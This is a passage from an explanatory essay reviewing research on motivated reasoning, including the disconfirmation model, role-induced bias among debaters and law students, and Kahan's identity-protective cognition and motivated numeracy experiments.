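Support for the death penalty changed less than belief in deterrence. With the corrected figures, going from two unfavourable reports to two favourable ones shifted support by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, and the estimates behind the opponents' figure weren't statistically significant. This is unsurprising, since many people oppose executions for reasons unrelated to deterrence. Someone who thinks the state has no right to kill can accept that the death penalty prevents murders and still want to abolish it.

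Guess and Coppock also gave 118 of their participants the original mixture, one report on each side. These participants judged the reports with just as much bias as the Stanford students had. Supporters rated the congenial report 4.1 points more convincing than the uncongenial one, and opponents favoured theirs by 2.2 points. Both groups also said that they had polarised. The original findings therefore replicate very well, but the inference drawn from them fails. People can rate a report poorly and still change their minds a little in response to it, which is a good reason to distinguish how people judge evidence from how they revise their beliefs.

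In another experiment, Guess and Coppock showed a national sample of 2,122 Americans evidence for or against gun control, less than a month after a mass shooting in Orlando. They again found no sign that the evidence pushed people's views in the opposite direction. Across their three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects ran in the direction of the evidence, though only 11 were statistically significant. These are averages over groups, so some individuals may have hardened their views while most moved toward the evidence. Participants also read calm summaries alone, and Guess and Coppock think people might react differently where the two sides routinely insult each other.

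### The search for objections

In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) proposed the disconfirmation model, which describes in four steps how people think through an argument they disagree with. Suppose Maria, the gun-control volunteer, reads: "Criminals avoid people who might be armed. Therefore, states should make it easy to get a permit."

1. The argument automatically brings related material to mind, including what Maria already believes about permits.
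2. If the conclusion fits her beliefs, she goes straight to judging the argument. This one doesn't fit.
3. Because of the conflict, she deliberately searches her memory for something to undermine the argument. She might remember that many criminals carry guns themselves (which attacks the premise) or that permit holders sometimes shoot people in quarrels (which attacks the conclusion).
4. She combines whatever she has found with other considerations, some of which may be unbiased, and decides how strong the argument is.

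If she had read an argument for strict permits, she would have skipped the third step and not looked for weaknesses, even though that argument might have had equally serious ones.

Edwards and Smith compared their model with two other explanations. One is that people on different sides have different things stored in memory. Maria knows mostly arguments for gun control, so she remembers those whatever she reads. The other is their reading of Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, in which people search their memory for support for the conclusion they prefer, whichever side the argument they read takes. All three explanations imply that Maria will mostly think of things that favour gun control, but they differ over how long she will take and how much she will think of.

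| Explanation | Time spent on the argument | Number of thoughts | Kind of thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconfirmation model | Longer if uncongenial | More if uncongenial | Mostly favour one's own side |
| Different stored beliefs | No clear prediction | Same for both | Mostly favour one's own side |
| Search for the preferred conclusion | Same for both | Same for both | Mostly favour one's own side |

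To test these predictions, Edwards and Smith surveyed students at the University of Michigan about a long list of issues, and 54 of them came back four to six weeks later to read 14 short arguments. There was one argument on each side of seven issues, such as abolishing the death penalty or hitting a child. Each argument had one premise and one conclusion. The students rated how well the conclusion followed from the premise, and the instructions stressed that this was different from whether they agreed with it. A computer timed their reading.

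On five of the seven issues, students spent significantly longer reading arguments that conflicted with their views and rated them as significantly weaker, typically about half as strong as arguments that agreed with their views. They spent about twelve seconds on an average argument. Moderates' ratings showed the same tendency on all 14 arguments, though most of those correlations were too weak to be statistically significant on their own.

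Afterwards, the students had three minutes per issue to write down whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions. They wrote more about conclusions they disagreed with, but this difference was significant on only three issues. On five issues, they wrote significantly more refutations when they disagreed than when they agreed.

The model failed on the other two issues, death sentences for murderers under 16 and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol. Edwards and Smith suggest that these issues were less familiar, so students had less reason to defend their opinions. The students did say they knew less about these issues, but Edwards and Smith proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

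The evidence is better for unequal scrutiny than for the exact steps of the model. The students listed their thoughts after they had rated the arguments, with only a conclusion in front of them, so we don't know whether they had the same thoughts while rating. They might also have read arguments they disagreed with more slowly because those arguments were less familiar. Edwards and Smith reply that students who read for longer also listed more thoughts. They also say that the differences in reading time were larger for people with strong feelings in their second experiment, but they didn't measure reading time in that experiment.

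The result also does little to undermine Kunda's account. Edwards and Smith list her among those who had already proposed that we scrutinise unwelcome arguments more closely, and their findings count against only one way in which a preference might steer memory.

Edwards and Smith's model, as stated, doesn't include a motive. A conflict between a conclusion and a belief sets off the search, and they leave open whether a wish to protect the belief plays any part. They list several motives that could produce the same steps, including a need for consistency, a desire to protect one's self-esteem, and the goal of accuracy. Someone who only wants to be right might check surprising conclusions more carefully because those are more likely to rest on a mistake, and Edwards and Smith think this can be rational. Longer reading times and more objections therefore don't show that anyone was engaged in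 motivated reasoning.

Other experiments come closer to isolating a motive. In one that Edwards and Smith describe, Ditto and Lopez (1992) had people test their own saliva for a made-up enzyme deficiency that supposedly led to pancreatic disorders. Those who got the bad result took about 30 seconds longer to accept that the test was complete, and they rated it as less accurate. They had a reason to hope they were healthy but no long-held belief about the enzyme to defend.

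### Strong feeling and moral conviction

In their second experiment, Edwards and Smith compared people who held the same opinion but felt more or less strongly about it. To limit differences in knowledge, they gave 212 Brown University students a test of facts about the death penalty and chose only from those with middling scores. The final 85 students each read one argument against the death penalty. Those with strong feelings about the issue didn't hold more extreme positions than the rest.

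Strong feelings seem to have made people attack an argument they disagreed with more, but not defend one they agreed with more. Supporters of the death penalty who felt strongly rated an argument against it lower than calmer supporters did, although the overall test of whether strong feelings widened the gap between ratings of congenial and uncongenial arguments fell just short of significance. They also wrote more refutations. Opponents of the death penalty who felt strongly wrote no more in support of the argument than calmer opponents did.

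Many of the extra attacks were repeats. Edwards and Smith had noticed this in the first experiment, even though the instructions asked for a different thought on each line. One student defended adoption by gay couples by writing that they could provide as much care as heterosexual couples, then added that they could provide as much monitoring and money. In the second experiment, people repeated themselves most when they felt strongly and had read an argument they disagreed with. Edwards and Smith couldn't tell whether these people had run out of new objections but still wanted to object, or were too worked up to notice that they were repeating themselves.

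People who take a long list of objections as a sign that an argument is weak will be misled when the objections repeat each other. Related research suggests that caring about an issue makes people overrate their own arguments. In *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, Fisher and Keil asked people to rate how well they could justify their position, then had them produce an argument for it and rate themselves again. The drop between the two ratings measured how much they had overestimated themselves, and it was larger for people who cared more about the issue. *Metacognition in argument generation* (2018) reports three more experiments in which emotional investment substantially increased this overestimation. Differences in the topics' complexity or familiarity didn't explain the effect.

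Maria may therefore be wrong about both sides of the debate. She finds plenty of fault with the case for concealed carry, but she has never noticed the gaps in her own case because nobody has made her write it out. As a result, the debate seems more one-sided to her than it is.

Another kind of investment is moral conviction, the belief that an attitude is connected to one's fundamental sense of right and wrong. A strong opinion needn't be a moral conviction. One person may oppose a new tax because it would cost her money, while her neighbour opposes it because he thinks it is theft. Even on abortion, people differ widely in how far they see their attitudes as moral. *Moralization and the 2012 U.S. Presidential Election Campaign* (2015), by Brandt, Wisneski and Skitka, reviews research which found that people think their moral convictions apply to everyone, whatever the local conventions.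 Such convictions also resist the influence of majorities and authorities.

We admire this resistance when someone refuses to go along with a cruel majority, but the same person may also dismiss a majority that knows something she doesn't.

To find out how an attitude becomes a moral conviction, Brandt and colleagues surveyed American voters twice before the 2012 election, starting with 1,513 people. They asked how much people's support for one candidate and opposition to the other reflected their moral beliefs, how they felt about the candidates, and what good or harm they expected if each one won. Strong feelings came both before and after increases in moral conviction. Overall, beliefs about harms and benefits came only after these increases, although moderates differed somewhat from liberals and conservatives.

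If people form a moral conviction first and list the harms later, their stand may not rest on a calm assessment of the consequences, even if they think it does. Refuting one of those harms may then not change the conviction much. However, the study followed people's opinions of two candidates over one campaign, and it couldn't rule out that something else was driving both the convictions and the beliefs.

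Some people may even know they are being biased. Kunda's illusion of objectivity seems to weaken when morality is involved. Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people endorse morally desirable beliefs, and feel justified in holding them, even when they think they lack the evidence. A man might believe his friend didn't steal the money because he thinks loyalty requires it, while admitting that a stranger would conclude otherwise. He can judge the evidence but doesn't think it should decide what he believes.

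### Telling good arguments from bad ones

Edwards and Smith wrote all of their arguments to be moderately strong, so they couldn't find out whether people still tell a good opposing argument from a terrible one. The clearest test uses formal logic, where every argument is either valid or invalid. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whether or not the premises are actually true.

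This argument is valid: "Anything that kills a human being should be illegal. Abortion kills a human being. Therefore, abortion should be illegal." People who think abortion should be legal ought to accept that it is valid and reject one of its premises. This one is invalid: "Anything that protects women's health should be legal. Abortion should be legal. Therefore, abortion protects women's health." Things can deserve to be legal for other reasons, but someone who likes the conclusion may not notice the error. In 2018, Vladimíra Čavojová, Jakub Šrol and Magdalena Adamus gave people logical arguments about abortion. Participants had trouble accepting valid arguments whose conclusions went against their views, and trouble rejecting invalid ones whose conclusions they agreed with.

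People rarely use syllogisms to argue about issues such as abortion, and someone who gets a logic puzzle wrong may only have found it too hard and relied on whether the conclusion sounded right. In three experiments described in Hedrih's (2025) *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann used arguments closer to the ones people read online. Participants said how far they believed claims such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S." and rated the quality of short arguments for or against them. The good arguments gave strong statistical or causal evidence, while the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Separately, 49 people compared the arguments side by side to make sure that the good ones seemed better.

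Participants rated good arguments above bad ones, but whether they agreed with an argument affected their ratings roughly three times as much as its quality did. In the second experiment, half of the participants rated the arguments before anyone asked for their opinions, and the results were the same. This makes it unlikely that participants relied on their beliefs only because they had just been asked about them.

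The third experiment included deliberately incoherent arguments, each containing some evidence for its conclusion and some against it. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order and ended with opposite conclusions. Participants on both the left and the right gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics. Better evidence can't explain this preference, because both versions contained the same evidence. Some participants may not have read very carefully, since Deans-Browne says the texts didn't make much sense to anyone who did.

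A smaller experiment with 152 Americans gives a better idea of what these effects mean. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) had people rate three kinds of 75-word arguments on a six-point scale. For legal abortion, the good argument discussed how to balance a woman's right to control her body against an unborn child's right to life. The appeal to authority relied on then-president Joe Biden's support for abortion rights. The inconsistent argument put a passage against abortion between two passages in favour of it. People rated good arguments 0.79 points above inconsistent ones, and inconsistent ones 0.66 points above appeals to authority.

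Each step on the seven-point belief scale changed an argument's rating by about 0.33 points. The six steps from one end of the scale to the other add up to 1.95 points, more than the 1.45-point difference between a good argument and an appeal to authority. So if Maria and her brother are at opposite extremes, their ratings of the same argument will differ by almost two points. Maria will also rate an appeal to authority that supports gun control about half a point higher than a good argument against it.

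In this experiment, the effect of belief was only a third larger than the effect of argument quality. Belief matters a lot, but the ratio between the two effects depends heavily on what researchers compare. Here they compared the difference between believers at opposite extremes with the difference between a particular set of good and bad arguments. If they had compared an extreme believer with someone neutral, the effect of belief would have been about one point, less than the effect of quality. If the bad arguments had been more absurd, the effect of quality would presumably have been larger.

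Deans-Browne and colleagues found no sign that people were worse at telling good arguments from bad ones when they disagreed with the conclusion. Participants rated every argument they disagreed with lower by a similar amount, but still rated the good arguments above the bad ones. In terms of signal detection theory, this looks much more like a higher acceptance threshold than a loss of sensitivity.

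This is compatible with the disconfirmation model, although the model may seem to imply that people who look for flaws only in arguments they disagree with should be especially good at spotting the bad ones among them. In the model, people search their memory for reasons against the premise or the conclusion. Maria's reasons for thinking that easy permits are dangerous will come to mind whether the argument is careful or silly, so they would lower her opinion of both kinds.

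The more strongly people believe something, the better they may be at telling good arguments from bad. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023), Deans-Browne and Singmann found this advantage when they sorted participants' ratings into two categories, strong and weak, and applied signal detection theory. It didn't appear when they analysed the same data with a different statistical model, so it may come from the method. If it is real, and also holds for arguments people disagree with, then Maria is better than an indifferent neighbour at recognising a good argument for concealed carry, even though she rates it lower.

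## How being assigned a side changes what people believe

Maria, the gun-control volunteer, chose her side, perhaps because she had read more about gun deaths than her neighbours, grew up among people who distrust guns, or enjoys an argument. Any of these might explain why she judges the case for concealed carry harshly, and her commitment to the group might have no effect. Researchers who compare strong believers with weak ones can't match them on every such difference, though Edwards and Smith tried to match them on knowledge.

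Jane Goodman-Delahunty, Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues found in 2010 that practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases leaned toward their own side. UC Irvine reports that more experienced lawyers didn't predict any better. But lawyers often choose their field, side, firm and clients, as Eigen and Listokin point out in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* (2012), so their predictions may reflect views they already held. Someone who thinks employers are usually in the right may well end up representing employers.

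If a random draw decides who argues which side, the two groups should start out alike on average, so a systematic difference in their later beliefs must come from the assignment. Researchers can detect this bias without knowing the truth. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, notes that when two such groups give different probabilities for the same event, at least one of them must be wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which.

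### Debaters

Competitive debaters are routinely assigned sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) used this practice to study 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person in 2019 and two online during the pandemic. The 19 motions included one regretting the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare after hearing the motion and could not do any research. They answered one survey just before the first speech and another after about an hour of debate.

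The surveys measured three things, the first of which was factual belief. Debaters gave the probability that a statement favoring one side was true. For the motion on free movement, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK.

The second was confidence in the case for the motion. Debaters estimated the probability that the side in favour would win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Their own debate was excluded, so they had no reason to raise the estimate just because they thought they were good speakers. They could win money for accurate answers to both kinds of question. Finally, they divided a sum of up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

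The two groups had the same average factual beliefs before the debaters knew the motions. The table shows the gaps between the groups afterwards. A positive number means that debaters leaned toward their assigned side.

| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the case (percentage points) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
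| Donations (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Before the debate, the first two gaps are each about a quarter of a standard deviation, while the donation gap could easily be chance. Only the online debaters answered the confidence question a second time. Their gap was already 6.9 points before the debate, so the rise to 7.9 is only about one point, smaller than it looks.

These effects are modest and, averaged over the three measures, about a fifth of the average effect in earlier laboratory experiments. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the earlier effects may be larger because laboratory researchers choose topics that leave plenty of room for bias and journals favour large effects. The size also varied a lot by topic, and the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average when debaters argued about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism. Even so,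 fifteen minutes on an assigned side divided the debaters' factual beliefs more than their own politics did. The gap between debaters whose politics fitted the motion and those whose politics didn't was 4.6 points. Politics would probably matter more among the general public, though, because most of the debaters were fairly liberal and some motions don't divide left from right.

An hour of good arguments from both sides didn't clearly shrink or widen the gap between the assigned sides, though the debaters did learn from the debate. Online, they could think of 2.8 arguments for the other side on average before the debate and 3.5 afterwards, and the political gap in factual beliefs shrank to 1.4 points. The researchers had a 79% chance of detecting a fall by half in the gap in factual beliefs between the assigned sides, so they could have missed a smaller one. When they asked the online debaters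 about the facts again at the end of the qualifying rounds, that gap was still 80% of its size just after the debates.

At the online competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues also randomly set the prize for accuracy at either €5 or €50. There was no sign that the larger prize reduced the gap in factual beliefs, which was 7.5 points with the €5 prize and 8.1 with the €50 prize. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but this drop wasn't statistically significant, so it's unclear whether the money helped. The debaters also had less to gain from accuracy than the prizes suggest. Compared with the adjudicators, who had no side to argue, their bias cost them an average of about €0.19 in expected winnings with the €5 prize and €2 with the €50 prize.

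Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a gap of about 4 points in factual beliefs, compared with 10 for the rest, but they were just as biased in their confidence. Perhaps experience reduces the bias in factual beliefs, or perhaps people less prone to it are more likely to stay in debating. The adjudicators, many of them experienced debaters, knew about the bias. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked them to predict the online debaters' answers, they expected a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, but the actual gap was 7.8.

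People assigned a side by an experimenter might take the assignment as a hint that the side is right, but debaters know that a draw decided their side. They are also used to such draws, so the assignment was unlikely to alert them to what the researchers were testing. Only 19% guessed something close to the main hypotheses, and excluding these participants didn't weaken the results.

### Law students and practising lawyers

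Law schools also assign sides in moot court competitions, where students argue a practice appeal. Eigen and Listokin studied these competitions at four American law schools over two years. Afterwards, students overwhelmingly thought the law favoured the side they had represented. According to Spamann, the assignment was effectively random at three of the four schools, and the median student had spent more than 30 hours on the case.

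Spamann found a similar bias after 40 minutes. In groups of three, 391 students in a corporate law course held mock Supreme Court arguments in *U.S. v. Newman*, a case about two fund managers who had traded on inside information that reached them through a chain of other people. One student in each group argued for the government, one for Newman, and one played a justice. In most semesters, students learned their role in class, read a short summary of the case for 15 to 30 minutes, and argued for ten minutes. They then predicted who would win.

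Half of the students assigned to represent the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of those assigned to be justices and 20% of those assigned to represent Newman. In the one semester when students learned their roles five days early, the gap between the two sides was about the same, though that semester differed from the others in several ways. As Spamann notes, a gap of 30 points is consistent with 70% of the students being unbiased.

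In the last two semesters, a random half of the students read a reminder that they had been advocates and a request for their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer" before they made their prediction. The gap between the two sides was 26 points among students who read the reminder and 31 points among students who learned their role in class and got no reminder. But the first figure comes from only 51 advocates and has a margin of error of 26 points either way, so the reminder may have done nothing or may have removed a good part of the bias.

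Lawyers are taught that they can argue for a client without letting it affect their own judgment. In *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) tested whether people have this control in ten experiments with 3,104 participants. In the first, people read about Harrison, a company's finance chief on trial for embezzling $1.5 million. Some read that he was guilty, and others that hackers had altered the records. Participants then learned whether they would prosecute or defend him in a computer game. Prosecutors pressed the space bar to clear the word "INNOCENT" from under his picture, and defenders did the same with "GUILTY". The five best players in each role would get $10.

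The participants also judged whether Harrison's good actions, such as carrying an old woman's groceries upstairs, and his bad ones, such as stealing a credit card, reflected his true self. Defenders said that 77% of the good actions and 33% of the bad ones did, while prosecutors said that 48% and 69% did. Pressing a space bar was enough to change what people thought of him, even though it didn't require them to think up any arguments.

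A second experiment separated being on someone's side from being nice to them. Attorneys had to frighten and shame Harrison to stop him from confessing, while interrogators had to befriend him to get a confession. The interrogators still thought worse of him than the attorneys did.

The third experiment tested most directly whether people can control the bias. Melnikoff and Strohminger told participants that they could win only by evaluating Harrison accurately, warned them that their role might bias them, and checked that they had understood. Defenders still thought his good actions (average rating 6.9) reflected his true self more than his bad ones (5.4). Prosecutors rated both kinds 6.4. The difference between the roles was about half as large as in the first experiment, but the two experiments differed in other ways and everyone in the third got the warning, so we can't tell how much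 it helped. Melnikoff and Strohminger conclude that the bias is automatic and can't be controlled. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that people who are trying to be unbiased don't eliminate it.

In each of the last two experiments, 200 lawyers imagined working either for a man named Harrison West or for Ineos, a chemical company suing him over trade secrets. Those on West's side thought better of his true self. The difference was smaller but remained when lawyers could enter a draw for $200 by correctly guessing whether he had stolen the secrets. These lawyers only imagined having a client, and their views of West's true self can't be checked against a right answer. Still, it should be easier to stay neutral about an imaginary client than about a real, paying one.

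### Three explanations

One explanation is that people persuade themselves in order to persuade others. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argue that speakers who don't believe what they are saying show signs of it, such as nervous tics, and that self-deception removes these signs. If they are right, believing in one's side should make a speaker more persuasive. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters scored slightly higher when their beliefs before the tournament happened to match the side they were assigned, but the result was only suggestive. Eigen and Listokin found instead that legal writing instructors judged overconfident students less favorably. Perhaps conviction helps in a live speech but hurts in a written brief, where the writer has to anticipate objections.

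People might also persuade themselves by accident. Someone who has to argue for one side looks mainly for arguments on that side, finds more of them, and forgets that the search was one-sided. Before the debates, debaters had come up with an average of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimated that this imbalance accounted for only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs, but 44% of the gap in confidence.

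Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. Leon Festinger, who developed the theory, thought people often relieve this discomfort by changing a belief. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring task and then tell someone it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, people who got $1 for this rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than people who hadn't had to say anything, while people who got $20 rated it only 0.4 points more interesting. The usual explanation is that $20 is a good enough reason to tell a small lie, but people who lied for $1 had to find another way to justify what they had done.

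This explanation fits assigned sides less well. A debater who defends a view she rejects has an excellent excuse, because a draw made her do it. Her beliefs also change before she has given her speech. In one of Melnikoff and Strohminger's experiments, participants expected to make a political advert either for or against another player. Before making it, they decided how much to reward this player's honest answers in a quiz and how much to fine the dishonest ones. People who would be campaigning for the player gave larger rewards and smaller fines, though they hadn't yet done anything that they needed to justify. (The people on the other side were also competing with the player for $5, so some of them may just have wanted to beat a rival.)

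The third explanation, coherence construction, is that people settle on the story that best fits conflicting evidence, then adjust their view of the evidence to fit that story. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, tested this with a theft case. Someone took €5,200 from a company safe at 7:14 one evening. A technician was 95% sure he saw Hans, an employee, hurrying out of the office at about 7:15, but he had seen Hans only once or twice before. At 7:17, a camera filmed a white car leaving, of the same make as Hans's. However, a manager saw Hans at a school across town at 8:00, and the drive takes 45 to 50 minutes.

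An intern working for the prosecution might reason as follows:

1. She starts out leaning slightly toward the story that Hans did it.
2. The story fits the technician's evidence, so he seems a bit more reliable. It conflicts with the manager's evidence, so the manager probably got the time wrong by a few minutes.
3. Now that the alibi looks weaker, the story looks better than it did at first.
4. The manager therefore seems even less reliable, and so on, until nearly everything seems to point to Hans.

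An intern for the defence can go through the same steps and conclude that the technician saw a stranger and that the white car belonged to somebody else.

If the other evidence has convinced you that Hans is guilty, it's reasonable to conclude that the manager probably got the time wrong. But it's an error to then treat the manager's mistake as a further reason to think he's guilty, because that counts the same evidence twice. In terms of Bayes' rule, the intern has let her conclusion change the likelihood ratio.

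Engel and Glöckner assigned 149 students in Bonn to act as interns for either the prosecution or the defence and gave them 20 minutes to sketch their side's case. The students then predicted what real judges had decided and earned €5 for a correct answer. They had finished playing the role by then and had no reason to favour either side, but 64% of the prosecution's interns predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of the defence's. In a second experiment with 92 students, where a correct answer earned €100 one time in ten, the figures were 56% and 40%. Neither gap is strong evidence alone. The first was statistically significant only in a test for a difference in the expected direction, and the second narrowly missed significance even in that test.

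The students had earlier rated similar evidence in unrelated stories, such as one about a bystander who is 95% sure he saw someone bring flowers for a colleague. After making their predictions, they rated the evidence again on the same scale, from −500 to 500. The prosecution's interns lowered their ratings of the evidence in Hans's favour by an average of 125 points and raised their ratings of the evidence against him by only 10. The defence's interns lowered their ratings of the evidence against him by 55 points and of the evidence in his favour by 16. Both groups therefore showed their bias mostly by discounting the other side's evidence, much as the death penalty opponents in Lord and colleagues' study did.

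These changes statistically accounted for the whole effect of the role on the students' predictions, while differences in which evidence they looked up accounted for none of it. This supports coherence construction, but the students re-rated the evidence only after making their predictions, so they may have adjusted their ratings to match.

Engel and Glöckner argue that the bias is more than motivated reasoning, because it persisted when the students' only incentive was to be right. But motivated reasoning could have caused the bias earlier. A student who wanted to write a good case for the prosecution may have talked herself into a distorted view of the evidence, and she could have kept that view after the role ended.

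Researchers could separate the explanations by varying when people learn their side. If people change their beliefs in order to be persuasive, those who learn their side after reading the evidence should change theirs too, because they still have to persuade others. According to coherence construction, their beliefs should change less, because they have already formed a picture of the case without favouring either side. In 1995, Linda Babcock and colleagues tested this with a mock lawsuit. Pairs who knew their sides before reading the file disagreed much more about a fair settlement than pairs who found out afterwards. A 2019 replication found an effect about half as large. The result favours coherence construction, though people who know their side while reading may also be looking for useful arguments.

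A better experiment would also vary whether people expect an audience and whether they have already argued their side. It would ask them to rate each piece of evidence before they reach a verdict. The first explanation predicts little bias without an audience, because there's nobody to persuade. Dissonance predicts more bias in people who have already argued, especially if they could have refused. Coherence construction predicts that the ratings will start to shift before anyone gives a verdict.

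### Belief in one's own side and knowledge of the other

An assigned side is a mild form of investment. A debater loses no friends if she decides that her side was wrong, and she may argue the opposite next week. So the effect on someone like Maria could be much larger, although random assignment to a side for an hour can't tell us how much larger. (Researchers have also randomly assigned people to groups, which is a separate test of identity.)

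These experiments also measure how strongly people believe in their own side, but rarely how accurately they can describe the other. The closest measure is the debaters' count of opposing arguments. After preparing for 15 minutes to attack a position, the online debaters said they could think of nearly three arguments for it, which doesn't suggest that they were unable to entertain it. But they reported only the number, and nobody checked whether a real supporter would have recognised the arguments. Spamann mentions another experiment by Babcock and colleagues, from 1997, in which the bias disappeared when people wrote down the weaknesses of their own case. It would have been hard to do this without some grasp of what the other side would say.

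None of these researchers had people with an assigned side write out the other side's case for its real supporters to judge.

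## Identity-protective cognition and the tests of it

Maria has more to lose than a debater if she changes her mind about gun control. Suppose she became convinced that strict permit rules don't prevent murders. Her change of mind wouldn't make anyone safer, because one volunteer's opinion won't change the law. But if she mentioned it at her group's next meeting, she might lose the trust of people she sees every week.

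The legal scholar Dan Kahan based the theory of identity-protective cognition on an imbalance between what people risk by being wrong and what they risk by disagreeing with their group. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) argues that an ordinary citizen loses nothing by being wrong about climate change or gun control, since nothing one person buys, says or votes for can change the risks anyone faces. But someone who disagrees with their group about such an issue can lose friends, reputation and even job opportunities. People therefore have a good reason to interpret evidence in whatever way keeps their beliefs in line with their group's.

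Kahan and colleagues call this rational for the individual, even if the resulting beliefs are poorly supported. But when all citizens protect their standing in this way, everyone is worse off, because the country will be slow to agree on what the evidence shows. They compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding a cow to a shared pasture, but together they use up the grass.

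The theory applies only to factual beliefs that have become signs of group membership, and most never do. Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, and Kahan and colleagues expect people to follow the evidence on questions like that.

Kahan's argument about the consequences of holding a belief has some gaps. Being wrong can seriously harm the believer. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) point out in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* that scepticism about Covid vaccines became a sign of membership in some conservative American groups, although refusing the vaccine could be fatal. Maria could also avoid her group's disapproval by changing her mind and keeping quiet about it. Kahan's argument explains why she should say what her group says, but not why she should believe it. Perhaps she can defend a view more convincingly if she believes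 it, as von Hippel and Trivers would expect, or perhaps she just hates hiding things from her friends.

Kahan and colleagues contrast their theory with a more familiar one, which they call the science comprehension thesis. This is the idea that people disagree about the facts because they understand science poorly and rely on quick, intuitive judgments. If so, people who are good with numbers should disagree less, and better science teaching should reduce the conflict. The researchers' own hypothesis, called motivated numeracy, is that people who are good with numbers will disagree more, because they have just as much to lose by breaking with their group and are better at finding support for what it believes.

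### Skin cream and handguns

In the spring of 2013, Kahan and colleagues tested the two predictions on 1,111 American adults. Participants took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers, and interpreted the results of a made-up experiment. In one version, doctors had given some patients a new cream for skin rashes and left others untreated, then counted how many rashes got better or worse over two weeks. Participants had to say whether patients who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than those who didn't.

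They saw the counts below and had to work out any percentages themselves. The percentages in the last column come from *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), which later reused the same numbers.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 of 298 (74.8%) |
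| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 | 107 of 128 (83.6%) |

The people who used the cream were more likely to get worse. About 75% of them got better, compared with about 84% of those who didn't use it. At a glance, the cream seems to work because far more of its users got better (223) than got worse (75), and more people got better with it than without it (107). But most rashes also cleared up without the cream, and more than twice as many people used it as didn't, so you have to compare the rates of improvement in the two groups to find out whether it helped.

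The researchers chose these numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. In a second version, they kept the numbers but swapped the headings "better" and "worse", so the shortcuts now suggested that the cream did harm when the right answer was that it worked.

The other two versions used the same numbers for cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns in public. In one, crime fell in 223 of the cities with a ban, so the quick answer was that bans reduce crime. The right answer was that cities with a ban were more likely than cities without one to see crime rise. The other version swapped the headings, which reversed both answers. Each participant saw only one of the four versions.

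Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. In the skin cream versions, 75% of those who had scored seven or more on the numeracy test answered correctly, while most people with low or middling scores didn't. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well. In the handgun versions, only 57% of the most numerate people answered correctly, and accuracy depended heavily on politics. Liberal Democrats did better when the correct answer was that bans reduce crime, and conservative Republicans did better when it was the reverse.

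Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate this gap at different levels of numeracy. Partisans who scored three on the numeracy test were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it fit their politics than when it didn't. For partisans who scored seven, the gap was 45 points. It was wider because number skills helped mainly when the right answer fit their politics. The table shows how many percentage points more likely a partisan who scored seven was to solve the handgun problem than one who scored three.

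| | Right answer congenial | Right answer uncongenial |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

To see how this could happen, suppose Maria supports the bans and is good with numbers. If 223 is the number of cities with a ban where crime fell, the table seems at first to show that bans work. She is pleased, so she stops there and gets the problem wrong. If 223 is the number of cities with a ban where crime rose, the table seems at first to show that bans backfire. That bothers her, so she works out the percentages and finds that they support her view. A friend who shares her view and is bad with numbers would be just as bothered but couldn't do the calculation.

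This resembles Edwards and Smith's disconfirmation model, in which people search for faults only in arguments they dislike. But here the search improves accuracy, and Maria goes wrong when she skips it.

The evidence for the wider gap was never very strong. The difference between 45 and 25 points is 20, with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could be as small as 4 points. Only about a tenth of the participants, around 110 people, scored seven or more on the numeracy test. That left fewer than 30 for each version of the problem, split between the parties.

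Kahan and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that people with average politics and average numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to solve the handgun problem when the right answer was that crime rose. The researchers suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected a ban to fail. If that's correct, an ordinary expectation changed people's answers about as much as politics did among the less numerate partisans. That makes it hard to be sure the gap between the parties comes from protecting an identity, because Democrats and Republicans also expect different things from gun laws.

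### Motivation to reason

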